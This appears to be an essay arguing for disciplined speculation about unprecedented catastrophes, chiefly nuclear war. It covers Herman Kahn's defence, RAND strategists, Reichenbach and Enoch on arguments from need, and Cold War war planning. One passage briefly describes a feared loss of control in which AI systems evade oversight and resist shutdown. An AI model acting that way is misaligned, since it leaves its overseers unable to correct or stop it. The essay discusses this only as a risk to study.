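# The Case for Disciplined Speculation About Unprecedented Catastrophe

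## Unprecedented catastrophes and the first people to study them

An unprecedented catastrophe is a very large harm of a kind that has never occurred. The standard example is a full nuclear war, and a more recent one is a catastrophic loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI). Studying such an event requires speculation, which here means reasoning about what could happen that goes beyond what the available evidence establishes. Since the early 1960s, some analysts have argued that this speculation is necessary because governments make decisions that raise or lower the danger whether or not anyone has thought it through. Critics answer that without past cases people can imagine anything they like, or that the thinking itself does harm. Much of the dispute is about whether speculation can be disciplined, meaning bound by stated rules that let evidence and critics correct it.

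### What is missing without past cases

Car accidents show the kind of data a risk analyst normally has. In the United States, 39,254 people died in traffic crashes in 2024 and an estimated 36,640 in 2025, according to the federal road safety agency NHTSA's release *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. The 2025 figure comes to 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or roughly one death a year for every 9,000 cars that each travel 10,000 miles. An insurer can set a premium from that rate, and an engineer can check whether it changes after a new kind of brake comes into use.

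The same records can be used to check the estimators. In April 2025, before the full count for 2024 was in, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities in 2024* (2025) projected 39,345 deaths. The projection was off by 91, about a quarter of one percent. This was a fairly easy test, because the year was already over. Still, anyone who wonders how far to trust the agency's next early estimate can look up its track record, which is a set of past judgments of the same kind whose outcomes are known.

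Nuclear war has neither a known rate nor a track record. Congress ordered a study of the problem in its defense legislation for 2020, and the National Academies published the resulting report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*, in 2023. The report explains that frequencies readily yield estimates of future risk where reliable statistics exist, but the committee found little direct evidence from which to estimate the probability of nuclear war. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, but Japan had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate in kind. The committee judged that Hiroshima and Nagasaki offer only limited information about the likelihood and effects of a war with modern nuclear weapons.

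No war has therefore yet involved two sides firing nuclear weapons at each other, but that record is hard to interpret. Suppose the chance of such a war had been one percent in every year since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, independently of other years. The chance of reaching 2026 without one would then have been 0.99 to the power of 77, or about 46 percent. With a yearly chance of one in a thousand, it would have been about 93 percent. The absence of such a war is plausible under both assumptions, although the first danger is ten times the second and might justify very different policies.

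Analysts do have some other evidence. The National Academies committee notes that they can learn a good deal about immediate deaths and injuries from physics and weapons tests, but less about fires in modern cities or effects on the climate. They use data from other disasters to estimate how survivors would behave. For some risks, they often have only expert judgment. The lack of a track record matters most here, because no expert has a history of nuclear war estimates that others could check for accuracy.

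### Scenario, forecast and plan

People who argue about catastrophes often confuse scenarios, forecasts and plans. A scenario describes a sequence of possible events, without necessarily predicting them. A forecast gives the probability of an event within some period. A plan sets out what somebody will do, either whatever happens or if a particular situation arises.

The National Academies committee treated "What can happen?" and "How likely is it?" as separate questions. It identified seven classes of scenarios that might lead to nuclear war, including accidental, unauthorized and misinformed ones, but did not assign a probability to any of the seven.

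A decision from the early 1960s involved a scenario, a forecast and a plan. Robert McNamara, then the US secretary of defense, approved building an extra factory for Minuteman missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union from American soil. His staff expected never to use the factory. Alain Enthoven, an economist who advised McNamara, explained the reasoning years later in *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*, an American Heritage interview about his time at the Pentagon. The scenario was a Soviet missile force much larger than American intelligence expected. The forecast was that this would probably not happen, so a critic who called the buildup unlikely would have agreed with the planners. The plan was to have the factory ready anyway, because it would save time if the larger force did appear and cost far less than building missiles that might not be needed.

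Scenarios matter to policy even when nobody mistakes them for forecasts. *Politically Unthinkable*, an article on Cold War debates about a Soviet first strike, points out that war plans, defense postures and arguments for buying particular weapons all rest on scenarios of nuclear use. Planners who picture only one kind of war will tend to buy weapons for that war, which is reason enough to scrutinize the scenarios they choose.

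### The nuclear strategists

The American armed forces began planning for nuclear war soon after 1945, with little experience to plan from. In *Should Strategic Studies Survive?*, a history of the academic study of strategy, Betts (1997) wrote that experience is the main teacher in military culture, and that nuclear weapons had put the most important level of warfare beyond it. That left an opening for civilians. In 1949 the political scientist Bernard Brodie called for a science of strategy modeled on economics, arguing that strategy is largely a matter of using limited resources efficiently. He was just starting to work with the RAND Corporation, a research organization that the Air Force had established. RAND later attracted Thomas Schelling, Albert Wohlstetter, Herman Kahn and others, most of them mathematicians, physicists or economists. These mostly civilian analysts, who reasoned about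 nuclear war from the late 1940s on, are the nuclear strategists.

The first people to study nuclear war had no past nuclear wars to examine, so they started from the technical facts about the weapons and worked out what each side would have reason to do. Enthoven's account of the B-70 bomber illustrates the method. The Air Force wanted the B-70 because it would fly higher and faster than earlier bombers, and so would be more likely to outrun enemy fighters. Analysts at RAND asked instead what would deter a Soviet attack, and concluded that the United States needed forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. Bombers are kept at a small number of air bases, where missiles can destroy them. In a crisis, that vulnerability might even invite an attack, since the enemy could hope to disarm the United States by striking first. Missiles on a submarine at sea don't create that incentive.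 McNamara's Pentagon therefore sped up the Polaris missile submarine program and gave up the B-70.

This argument relied on facts about bases and missiles, which anyone with access could check, and on an assumption about how Soviet leaders would weigh their options, which was much harder to check. It did not draw on any past nuclear war. The lack of such evidence was both part of the field's appeal and a weakness. Betts observes that nuclear strategy suited deductive logic and game theory (the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose) partly because there was "no messy store of historical evidence" to complicate it.

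The lack of cases also changed who could claim authority. Enthoven worked at RAND from 1956 to 1960, then moved to the Pentagon, where he became the best known of McNamara's young civilian analysts, the "whiz kids". In a dispute over strategic plans he told an officer, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Betts quotes the line from Fred Kaplan's 1983 history *The Wizards of Armageddon* and calls it arrogant.

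The remark was also true, since neither man had any experience of nuclear war. But that gave the economist no knowledge that the general lacked, and practical knowledge of how forces operate was still useful. Betts describes later research, much of it from the 1980s, which found that the real limits of command and control systems undermined much of the accepted theory about what made the nuclear balance stable. Brodie, who had originally called for a science of strategy, left RAND in 1966, dismayed at how little diplomatic and military history some of the eminent economists in the field knew.

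Enthoven did not think the generals had a better method. In a lecture at the Naval War College, he conceded that some people would resent "dispassionate, cold analysis" of war, but said there was "no sensible alternative in the nuclear age." TIME's *Defense* reported the lecture in a profile of him at thirty-two.

### Kahn's two books

Most of this work circulated among specialists until Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, took it to the public. His *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) grew out of twelve hours of lectures he gave at Princeton in 1959. It sold 30,000 copies and caused a sensation, writes John Wohlstetter (2010) in *Herman Kahn*, a selection of Kahn's works published by the Hudson Institute, which Kahn co-founded. Thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, can explode with the force of millions of tons of TNT, compared with thousands for the bombs of 1945. Kahn discussed how a war with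 such weapons might start, how it might end and what would be left afterwards.

He also argued that preparation could affect the outcome. In *Closed System*, a hostile reviewer, Shuttleworth, took the central thesis to be that a nuclear war need not end in total devastation if there were widespread civil defense (shelters and similar measures for the population). Shuttleworth granted the point but mocked it, saying that casualties would be very low if everyone moved to the moon first.

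Kahn dedicated the book to "anticipating, alleviating and avoiding crises", and he feared that without clearer thinking a cataclysm would come by 2000, perhaps as early as 1965. No cataclysm came, but this conditional forecast is difficult to score because nobody can say whether thinking about nuclear war became clear enough to prevent one. According to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, Kahn believed that people could plan better for the future even though they could not predict it, and none of his war scenarios ever came about. A scenario is bad if events could not have unfolded that way or if it leads people to prepare for the wrong thing, not simply because it never happened.

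The reaction to the book was fierce. The mathematician James Newman called it "a moral tract on mass murder" and asked whether Herman Kahn really existed. The New York Review of Books recalled that question five years later. By then, many people saw Kahn as the model for Dr. Strangelove, the deranged adviser in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film. Some critics disputed Kahn's strategy or research methods, but much of the criticism was about whether anyone should have written such a book at all, as Kahn complained in *In Defense of Thinking* (1962).

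That essay is the opening chapter of his second book on the subject, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (Horizon Press, 1962). By then Kahn had left RAND and helped found the Hudson Institute. He set out to answer the people who thought he should have kept quiet, and to correct the common picture of nuclear war as a single "spasm" in which both sides fire everything at once. Not every reader was hostile this time, and the Kirkus reviewer thought the book might well change minds on the fringes of the movement against nuclear arms.

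### Artificial intelligence and the indispensability defense

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI face a similar gap in the evidence. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The worst fear is of a misaligned superintelligence that people can no longer correct or switch off. This could happen if AI systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific assessment from February 2026. Experts differ widely on how likely such a loss of control is. Computer Weekly reported that the assessment judged systems not yet capable of it and found too little evidence to determine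 when or how they might become so. Smaller failures already occur, such as fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice, and researchers can collect and count them. But there are no cases of catastrophic loss of control to count, just as there are none of nuclear war between nuclear powers. The assessment itself, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early and may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

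According to the indispensability defense, people need systematic speculation about a possible catastrophe because they cannot avoid making decisions that affect it. Even doing nothing leaves some level of danger in place, and without such speculation they will base their decisions on assumptions that nobody has examined.

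## Herman Kahn's argument, premise by premise

Kahn wrote "In Defense of Thinking" to answer his critics, so a reader has to pick the premises out of rebuttals and analogies. Many of these critics thought it immoral even to ask his grim questions, such as how likely an accidental war is, whether the survivors would envy the dead, and how many American lives a president would risk by standing firm in a crisis.

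### Three objections and Kahn's answers

Kahn counted three basic objections to asking such questions. Some critics held that nobody should think about nuclear war in a detailed, rational way. Others accepted such thinking only if the military, or at least the government, did it in secret. A third group accepted analysts outside the government but wanted them to keep their results from the public.

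Kahn spent most of the chapter on the view that nobody should think about nuclear war. He began with forced prostitution in Victorian England, then called white slavery. By his account, traffickers seized or tricked thousands of girls into brothels every year, and the practice lasted in England long after other European countries had largely wiped it out. Silence helped the traffickers because reformers could hardly rouse the public against something that nobody could mention in company, and girls brought up in ignorance did not recognize the danger. Kahn thought that shame about illness still did similar damage in 1962, when some people went without treatment because they could not bear to learn about their symptoms.

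Kahn accepted that it is often better not to think about an evil when thinking cannot improve it. Everyone is going to die, he pointed out, and life would be nearly impossible if people dwelt on it. He objected only when reluctance to consider a danger brings the danger nearer. This concession limits his defense to dangers that somebody can affect, and it gives a person with no say in the matter little reason to worry about nuclear war.

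Some critics feared that detailed study would make planners callous, or suspected that a man who studies war must like war. Kahn replied that people don't apply this standard to surgeons. He argued that even a repressed sadist can do useful work in an operating room, and that nobody holds up pictures of the patient's children during surgery. When critics complained of the "icy rationality" of RAND and the Hudson Institute, he was tempted to ask whether they would prefer "a warm, human error". He wanted analysts to write about war in plain professional language, because he thought awe suited people who come to worship better than people who come to criticize and change things.

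Another objection was that calculation is useless when decision-makers are irrational. Kahn compared this to saying that nobody can use rational methods to design a safety system for an insane asylum. A sensible governor would still hire a trained engineer, who would take the inmates' irrationality into account.

Kahn's answers about secrecy were more cautious. One critic asked him to consider a parent in a burning building who can save only one of two children. The critic argued that the parent will decide on the spot, so agonizing beforehand would not have helped, and agonizing in front of the children would have been worse. Kahn granted that this might be true of the parent, but he thought a country was different because its preparations affect both what it can do in an emergency and the risks it runs before then. Thinking about fire in advance might have helped the family too, since they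 might have bought a ladder.

On public discussion, Kahn argued that ordinary citizens in a democracy end up deciding when experts disagree, so they should know something about the subject. He added that people outside official channels might have useful ideas. If specialists withdrew into private discussions, he warned, the public would grow more naive and more likely to be outraged when it finally heard one. He accepted that some technical details of weapons had to stay classified, but thought open sources often came close enough. Still, he conceded that some or all of the objections to public discussion might be sound: "I do not know for sure, but I think they are wrong."

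### Where the analogies fall short

These analogies make the refusal to think look foolish, but they come from fields where people have evidence. A reformer could visit Victorian brothels and talk to the victims, so silence was keeping known facts from spreading. Ending the silence about nuclear war would spread some known facts about weapons, but none about how such a war unfolds. Kahn also compared his critics to ancient kings who punished messengers for bringing bad news. But a messenger had usually come from the battle, while an analyst who describes a future war relies on a good deal of conjecture, and a listener may fairly ask where it came from.

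The comparison with surgeons has a similar gap. A hospital can tolerate a surgeon with ugly motives because it can count how many patients recover. Kahn was right that an analyst's motives do not settle whether the analysis is sound. But when people cannot check conclusions against outcomes, they have to rely more on the analyst's judgment and honesty, so an analyst's motives matter more than a surgeon's.

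The asylum analogy holds up better. Kahn used it against the claim that reason is useless wherever the people involved are unreasonable, and one counterexample refutes a claim that broad. Still, an engineer designing an asylum can watch how the inmates behave and learn from escapes at other asylums. Kahn's analysts could include an irrational Soviet leader in their scenarios, but they had much less evidence of what such a leader would do once cities were burning.

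### The five premises

Without the analogies, the argument comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. The catastrophe is possible, and nobody knows its probability to be negligible.
2. People are already making choices that affect it.
3. Those choices rest on assumptions about it, whether or not anyone has examined them.
4. Examined assumptions serve those choices better than unexamined ones.
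5. The gain from examining the assumptions exceeds the harm.

Therefore, someone should examine the catastrophe systematically.

Kahn never laid the argument out like this. He argued for some of the premises and took others for granted.

Kahn mostly just asserted that thermonuclear war was possible. It might seem insane or highly unlikely, he wrote, but it was "not impossible." Few readers in 1962 needed persuading, since both superpowers had built the bombs and the means to deliver them. But the argument needs a stronger premise, because many disasters are not impossible and nobody could study them all. The arsenals strengthened it by giving people a specific reason to doubt that the probability of war was tiny. When critics object that anything can be imagined, it becomes important to decide how strong such a reason must be before a danger deserves study.

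Kahn's most convincing argument was that people were already making choices. The United States had thermonuclear bombs. Most Americans wanted neither to disarm unilaterally nor to start a preventive war, so the country would keep weapons whose risks nobody could fully calculate. Disarming would have had consequences too. Kahn asked whether a disarmed America would be relying on the Russians to protect it from the Chinese.

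The premise that choices rest on assumptions holds for many people, but not for everyone. Kahn noticed that many people who rejected analysis already assumed that the current system must end in total annihilation. That is a strong assumption about nuclear war, and it makes the decision easy, since almost any risk is better than certain disaster. But a pacifist who would refuse to use nuclear weapons whatever the consequences does not need to know whether a war would kill ten million people or a billion. Kahn left room for this position by asking his question conditionally: if people's views on disarmament depend on the expected damage, how much damage would they be willing to risk? Defense ministries are rarely in the pacifist's position. They have to decide how many missiles to buy, where to put them and who may order a launch, and they cannot do any of that without some picture of how a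 war might start.

Kahn largely assumed that people are better served by assumptions they have examined. He wrote that people must learn as much as they can about the risks in order to act intelligently, and that badly informed kings had made serious errors. Both remarks are about information, but a study of an unprecedented war can consist only partly of information. Analysts have to supply the rest from models and judgment. Kahn admitted that oversimplified models could mislead them, and complained that his critics put little effort into exposing such faults. The political scientist Philip Green tried harder four years later in *Deadly Logic*. An unexamined assumption may also happen to be right, and an analyst may replace a vague guess with a precise error that people trust more.

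The field's later history gives some evidence on both sides. Mainstream theorists had rejected "counterforce" targeting, aiming at the enemy's military forces instead of its cities, because they thought it made war more likely. Political leaders talked as if they agreed. According to Betts, scholars then learned from declassified documents and interviews with people who knew the plans that the military had never abandoned counterforce. Much civilian thinking had therefore relied on a false picture of America's own war plan. It took further study to expose the mistake, which counts in favor of examining assumptions. But scholars could correct this mistake because war plans are documents that can eventually be read, and no document can show how a president would behave after the first exchange of missiles.

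Kahn devoted much of the chapter to the harm that thinking might do, because that was his critics' worry. He gave reasons for discounting particular harms but did not compare their size with that of the benefit. The scale of the catastrophe does not settle the matter, because it magnifies harm as much as benefit. Suppose that a war would kill 100 million people and that a program of study lowers the chance of war by one in a million. On average it saves 100 lives, which easily justifies paying a few salaries. If the program instead raised the chance by one in a million, perhaps by making leaders too confident that their country would survive, it would kill 100 people on average. A defender of the research therefore needs some reason to believe that it lowers the danger. Carol Cohn, a scholar who spent time among American defense analysts in the 1980s, is one of the critics who doubt that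 it does.

### What does not follow

If all five premises are true, somebody should study nuclear war systematically, but it does not follow that any given estimate is right. A town that needs to know how high the next flood will be has a good reason to hire a hydrologist, but that need is no reason to believe the hydrologist's figure. In *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, Kahn (1984) guessed, in his own word, that someone would use nuclear weapons within the next hundred years, more likely in a small and limited way than in an all-out war. The need for an answer does not make that guess more reliable.

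No particular policy follows either. In the same chapter, Kahn opposed a freeze on nuclear weapons and favored "damage limitation", which covered missile defenses, civil defense and strikes on enemy forces. He suggested these measures might reduce deaths in a nuclear war to perhaps 10 to 40 million, from 50 to 100 million without them. His opponents feared they would make American leaders more reckless in a crisis or frighten the Soviets into striking first. Kahn answered that damage limitation would not materially raise the likelihood of war.

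If damage limitation reduced deaths from 50 million to 40 million, the benefit would disappear if war became 25 percent more likely. If it reduced deaths from 100 million to 10 million, war would have to become ten times as likely to cancel the benefit. Both cases fall within Kahn's ranges. To choose between them, a government needs evidence about missile defenses and Soviet fears. The principle that somebody must think about nuclear war does not provide that evidence.

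People who think about nuclear war still reach opposite conclusions. Kahn quoted the writer Jonathan Schell, who had thought hard about the subject and wanted all nations to give up violence together. Kahn considered this proposal irrelevant to anything a government could do. But he also disagreed with the hawks on some points, and judged it immoral for NATO to plan on using nuclear weapons first merely to avoid the trouble and cost of better conventional defenses.

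The argument also leaves open who should study nuclear war. In Kahn's asylum a trained engineer is available, and the only alternative is to let an inmate do the design. In 1962 people disputed whether the analysts at RAND and Hudson had comparable training for their task. As a co-founder of Hudson, Kahn had a stake in the answer. That doesn't prove him wrong, but a reader who agrees that somebody should study nuclear war may still prefer historians, diplomats or a rival institute.

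### Whether needing a belief is evidence for it

Philosophers have also made arguments from need outside nuclear strategy, and two of them help show how much such arguments can establish. Hans Reichenbach offered one in response to the problem of induction, which concerns inferences from what people have observed to what they have not, such as the inference from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* traces the problem to David Hume, who in 1739 presented a dilemma that appears to rule out any reasoning from the premises of such an inference to its conclusion.

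Reichenbach, in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, agreed with Hume that nobody can demonstrate that induction works, but he thought people had good practical reasons to use it anyway. They are like a patient who will die without an operation and so agrees to it, even though it may fail.

Suppose that an observer has seen *n* cases and that *m* of them had some feature. Reichenbach's rule is to estimate the long-run proportion as *m/n* and to revise the estimate with each new case. If the proportion settles toward some value as cases accumulate, then for any margin of error, the estimate will eventually come within that margin of the value and stay there. If the proportion never settles, there is no long-run value for any rule to find. A person who follows Reichenbach's rule will therefore eventually find the long-run value, to within any chosen margin, if there is one.

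This provides no evidence that the proportion will settle. The patient has a reason to agree to the operation but no new reason to expect to survive it. When Kahn's argument works, it works in much the same way, by giving people a reason to carry out an inquiry without showing that the results will be reliable.

Kahn's case is also harder to make than Reichenbach's. Reichenbach's patient has nothing to lose, because the alternative is certain death. A country that declines to study nuclear war does not face certain war, and the study might make things worse. Kahn therefore needs the further premise that the study does more good than harm.

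Reichenbach's guarantee also applies only to the long run, and other rules share it. One rule, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, uses *(m + 1)/(n + 2)* instead of *m/n*. The two formulas give nearly the same answer when *n* is large, but they can differ on a short record. In the 77 years since 1949, no two countries have fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides. From that record, Reichenbach's rule gives a yearly chance of zero for such a war, while Laplace's gives 1 in 79, or about 1.3 percent. The estimates would converge if the record were long enough, but a nuclear war might kill the people keeping the record before then.

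David Enoch has made a bolder claim about what need can justify. He holds that there are objective truths about what people ought to do, which people discover rather than invent. Some philosophers of mathematics argue that people are justified in believing in numbers because the best scientific theories cannot do without them, and Enoch modeled his own argument on theirs in *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007). He accepted that nobody needs objective truths about what to do to explain anything, but argued that people need them to deliberate.

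Deliberation here means trying to choose what to do, as Tristram McPherson and David Plunkett put it in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*. According to a review of Enoch's later book, *Taking Morality Seriously*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he starts from the feeling people have when they deliberate that there is an objectively right answer to find. Enoch infers that deliberation commits people to the existence of such answers. Since they cannot simply give up deliberating, he concludes that they are justified in believing in what it requires. In his 2003 dissertation, *An argument for robust metanormative realism*, he called this kind of indispensability "just as respectable" as the explanatory kind.

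If Enoch is right, needing a belief can sometimes justify holding it. Worsnip argues in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability* that the analogy between explanation and deliberation fails, and that a person could accept the argument from explanation while rejecting the argument from deliberation. If a physicist explains lightning by citing electrons and there are no electrons, the explanation is wrong, but a person who deliberates in the mistaken belief that objective answers exist can still reach a decision. So deliberation seems to require the belief without requiring it to be true. *Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics* answers further criticisms of Enoch by Alan Baker and Mary Leng.

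Kahn's defenders do not have to wait for the debate over Enoch's argument to be settled, because even if the argument succeeded completely, it would not support any particular estimate. An official deciding how to base American missiles must assume something about how quickly Soviet leaders would respond to an attack, but need not assume ten minutes rather than an hour. Enoch argues for a belief that he thinks all deliberation involves, while strategists mostly disagree about beliefs that people can replace and still deliberate.

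A strategist might get a little more out of Enoch's approach. Perhaps anyone who deliberates about nuclear war must believe that policy affects it, since nobody can sensibly weigh options while believing that the choice will make no difference. But needing a belief in order to deliberate doesn't make it true. A driver whose brakes have failed also has to believe that they might work to see any point in pressing the pedal. Whether policy affects the risk of war is a factual question, and the evidence for it comes from how weapons and governments behave.

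### Who decides if civilian experts do not

Some of Kahn's critics would have left the thinking to the military or the government. Two later scholars, Hedley Bull and Richard Betts, defended civilian experts as a profession. In *Strategic Studies and Its Critics*, Bull (1968) observed that civilian analysts had become a distinct profession in the West, and that critics had questioned their methods, usefulness and even integrity from the start. He thought some of the attacks were too scurrilous to deserve a reply, but that others raised important issues. Robert Ayson, in a chapter of Bell and Thatcher's *Remembering Hedley* (2008), describes the essay as an attempt to defend a subject that some considered morally and intellectually indefensible.

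In a passage Betts quotes, Bull explains that the profession's standing was so shaky because people disagree about what a state should do with its military force, and so will not agree about the value of those who study its use, as they broadly do for those who study medicine or architecture. This is a further problem for Kahn's comparison with surgeons, because a surgeon and a patient both want the patient to recover, while a strategist and a critic may want quite different things from an army.

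Bull had some experience of bringing experts and critics together. In the 1960s he headed an arms control research unit at the British Foreign Office and set up a committee of outside advisers. Coral Bell, who belonged to it for a while, recalls in Bell and Thatcher that the members listened to and argued with the physicist Patrick Blackett, who thought Western policy was all wrong. Many people regarded Blackett as practically a traitor. Bell says the meetings improved her own understanding of politics, though she does not know whether they helped Bull.

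Betts made the case for civilian experts in 1997, after the Cold War had ended and the political scientist David Baldwin had suggested that it might be time to abolish security studies as a separate field. Somebody has to decide the size of the defense budget and what it should buy. Betts argued that if civilian strategists do not share in that decision with the professional military, either "ignorant civilians" will make it or the military will make it alone.

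Officers know far more than most civilians about how forces operate, but their careers depend on the services whose doctrines they would have to question. Betts gives the example of Andrew Krepinevich, who harshly criticized the US Army's doctrine in Vietnam and finished his career as a lieutenant colonel. Perry Smith published an unflattering account of Air Force planning and still became a general, thanks to a patron. Two careers do not prove much, but Betts adds that most officers who challenge their services wait until they retire.

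Betts's argument requires less of the experts than Kahn's did. He has to show only that governments decide better when informed outsiders can question the military's preferences, not that civilians can predict the course of a nuclear war. Much of what those outsiders know, such as what a weapon costs or how an army fought its last war, can also be checked by ordinary means.

His list of alternatives is too short, though. By his own account, many officers had earned business degrees or social science doctorates since the 1940s, so a military that decided alone would be less narrow than it once was. Civilian experts can also do damage. Betts writes that advocates of cost-effectiveness analysis in McNamara's Pentagon "blithely overruled traditional military judgment" and showed the limits of economic analysis in the process. He also thinks few practicing academics in the field have had much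 direct influence on policy since the 1960s, with Henry Kissinger as the main exception. If so, universities could lose some of their strategists without much immediate effect on who decides, although Betts points out that academics also influence policy through their students.

Betts closed by arguing that studying war is worth the risk of wasted effort. If war becomes obsolete, the wasted effort will have been a small loss, and if it does not, future generations may be glad that somebody kept up the knowledge. But the loss is small only if wasted effort is the only harm. Betts himself says that early Cold War strategists gave overwhelming attention to the least likely type of war and turned late to the most likely. By the time the United States went to war in Vietnam, they had well-developed theories of nuclear deterrence but much less to offer on how to fight guerrillas.

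## What refusing to think can cost

Kahn argued that people cannot avoid choosing, and that they choose better once they have examined their assumptions. A simple calculation helps show when he was right. The history of American nuclear planning offers some evidence of whether inquiry helped in practice.

### What a study is worth

Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and fully prevents a $1 billion loss that has a 0.5 percent chance of happening. Someone who skips the precaution will lose $5 million on average (0.5 percent of $1 billion), which is less than the precaution costs, so skipping it is the better choice. The precaution pays for itself only if the probability of the loss is above 1 percent.

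Someone who refuses to think about the danger, and so does nothing, acts exactly like a person who has judged its probability to be below 1 percent. Doing nothing happens to be right in this example, but a person who has not looked into the danger cannot know that. There is no neutral default, because even inaction suits only some probabilities. The same is true when a government waits for firmer evidence about AI.

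It is often easier to take a precaution later than to undo one, which is a good reason to wait when two options look about equally good. But waiting only helps if the danger leaves time to act, so the argument for waiting also depends on an assumption about the danger.

Now suppose that somebody can commission a study first. The study raises an alarm 90 percent of the time if the danger is real and 10 percent of the time if it is not. In 10,000 such situations, the danger is real in 50, and the study raises an alarm in 45 of those. It also raises a false alarm in 995 of the other 9,950. Since 45 of the 1,040 alarms are correct, an alarm raises the probability of the danger from 0.5 percent to about 4.3 percent. This is well above 1 percent, so the precaution becomes worth taking.

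Taking the precaution after every alarm costs 10,400 in total, and the five real dangers that the study misses cost another 5,000. Over 10,000 situations, the expected loss is about 1.5 per situation, compared with 5 without the study. The study is therefore worth commissioning if it costs less than about 3.5 per situation, a figure economists call the value of information.

The result depends on the alarm being nine times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, a likelihood ratio of nine. If alarms are equally likely either way, an alarm leaves the probability at 0.5 percent and the study is worthless. It does harm if people trust it anyway. If alarms occur 10 percent of the time regardless of the danger, someone who takes the precaution after each one will lose 5.5 on average, more than they would without the study. Even a slightly informative study may be useless, because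 in this example an alarm can push the probability past 1 percent and change the decision only if the likelihood ratio is above roughly two.

The indispensability defense therefore depends on inquiry being informative and on somebody acting on the results. If a government acts on only one alarm in five, the study's value drops from about 3.5 to about 0.7.

### Why planners left out fire

A nuclear explosion destroys buildings with a blast wave, and its heat sets fire to things much farther away. These fires can merge into a mass fire, or firestorm, in which rising hot air pulls in violent winds from every side. American war planners nevertheless left fire out of their damage calculations for decades. The historian Lynn Eden tried to explain why in *Whole World on Fire* (2004).

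*It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr 2004) summarizes Eden's argument and publishes government documents that bear on it. Eden's explanation is that the Air Force's "organizational frame", its settled way of defining and solving problems, centered on blast. The frame came from the bombing campaigns of the Second World War. By the early 1950s, Air Force intelligence analysts had a numerical system that predicted blast damage quite accurately. They knew that nuclear weapons could start mass fires but thought too many imponderables were involved to predict them, and they did little to reduce the uncertainty. Before a 1953 test in Nevada, the testers even made a house highly resistant to fire so that they could measure the blast better.

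Leaving out fire damage made the weapons look weaker than they were. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War* quotes Eden as writing that a firestorm would reach "two to five times farther than blast damage". Since area grows with the square of distance, a firestorm would cover four to twenty-five times the area. Planners who counted only blast therefore asked for more warheads than their goals required and underestimated how many civilians would die around a military target.

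The physicist Harold Brode took up the neglected question of fire damage in the late 1970s. In a 1983 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, Brode and Richard Small concluded that predictions of fire damage could be as reliable as predictions of blast damage. Brode's team then developed a method that war planners were close to using by the early 1990s. But Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the planning staff, cancelled the research. "Fire is gravy," he said, meaning that it would only make everything worse and didn't need to be measured. By Burr's account, the Pentagon seems to have shown more interest in the late 1990s, but the records are classified.

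Peter Zimmerman (2005), in a review also titled *Whole World on Fire*, accused Eden of mistaking ordinary bureaucratic inertia for a conspiracy, and pointed out that nobody had reliable methods for calculating mass fires until the 1980s. Two letters headed *Book Review on Fire* disputed the review. Eden answered that the book argues vigorously against explaining the omission by organizational interests, let alone by a conspiracy. Brode (2005) also doubted there had been a conspiracy, but agreed with Eden that early plans might have looked different if fire had received as much effort as blast. Brode, who had worked on blast for the first few decades of a career, recalled that the people who built the targeting method included experts on how structures respond to shock but no comparable experts on fire.

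Zimmerman's point explains why planners had no figures for fire in 1960, but not why so few people had tried to produce any. Because the planners treated fire as unpredictable, they didn't study it, and it stayed unpredictable for another twenty years.

### The first integrated war plan

The same planning staff had ignored an earlier warning about fire. In 1960 it drew up the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, called SIOP-62 because it was for fiscal year 1962. General Thomas Power, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers, oversaw the work, as Burr recounts in *The Creation of SIOP-62* (2004). The plan called for a massive strike on military bases, government centers and cities in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. It was projected to kill an estimated 108 million Soviets, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles, more than 214 million people in all, according to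 Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

The planners had focused on being nearly certain of destroying each target and had thought much less about how much destruction was enough. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that gets government records declassified, the plan would have used three 80-kiloton weapons on a Russian city the size of Nagasaki. A single bomb of about 20 kilotons had devastated Nagasaki. For the most important targets, the staff may have wanted as much as a 97 percent chance of success. If each weapon has a 70 percent chance of destroying a target, two have a 91 percent chance and three have a 97 percent chance. A demand for near certainty can thus add thousands of warheads to a plan without anyone deciding that a larger attack is needed.

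Several senior officials objected at the time. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, complained that even the damage at Hiroshima would not have met the plan's standard for destruction. He also wrote that there would certainly be "many firestorms" beyond the area of blast damage. George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, told President Eisenhower that the staff had neglected both fire and fallout. Eisenhower confided to an aide that the briefing "frightened the devil out of me."

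These objections changed little. Thomas Gates, the defense secretary, wanted the staff to count damage from more than blast, but he left office in January 1961. That June the staff answered that firestorms "may or may not occur" and kept its method. The plan appalled his successor, McNamara, but the first version revised under him was still massively destructive (National Security Archive, 2007). A June 1964 military review still included an option to destroy the Soviet Union as a "viable" society (National Security Archive, 2018).

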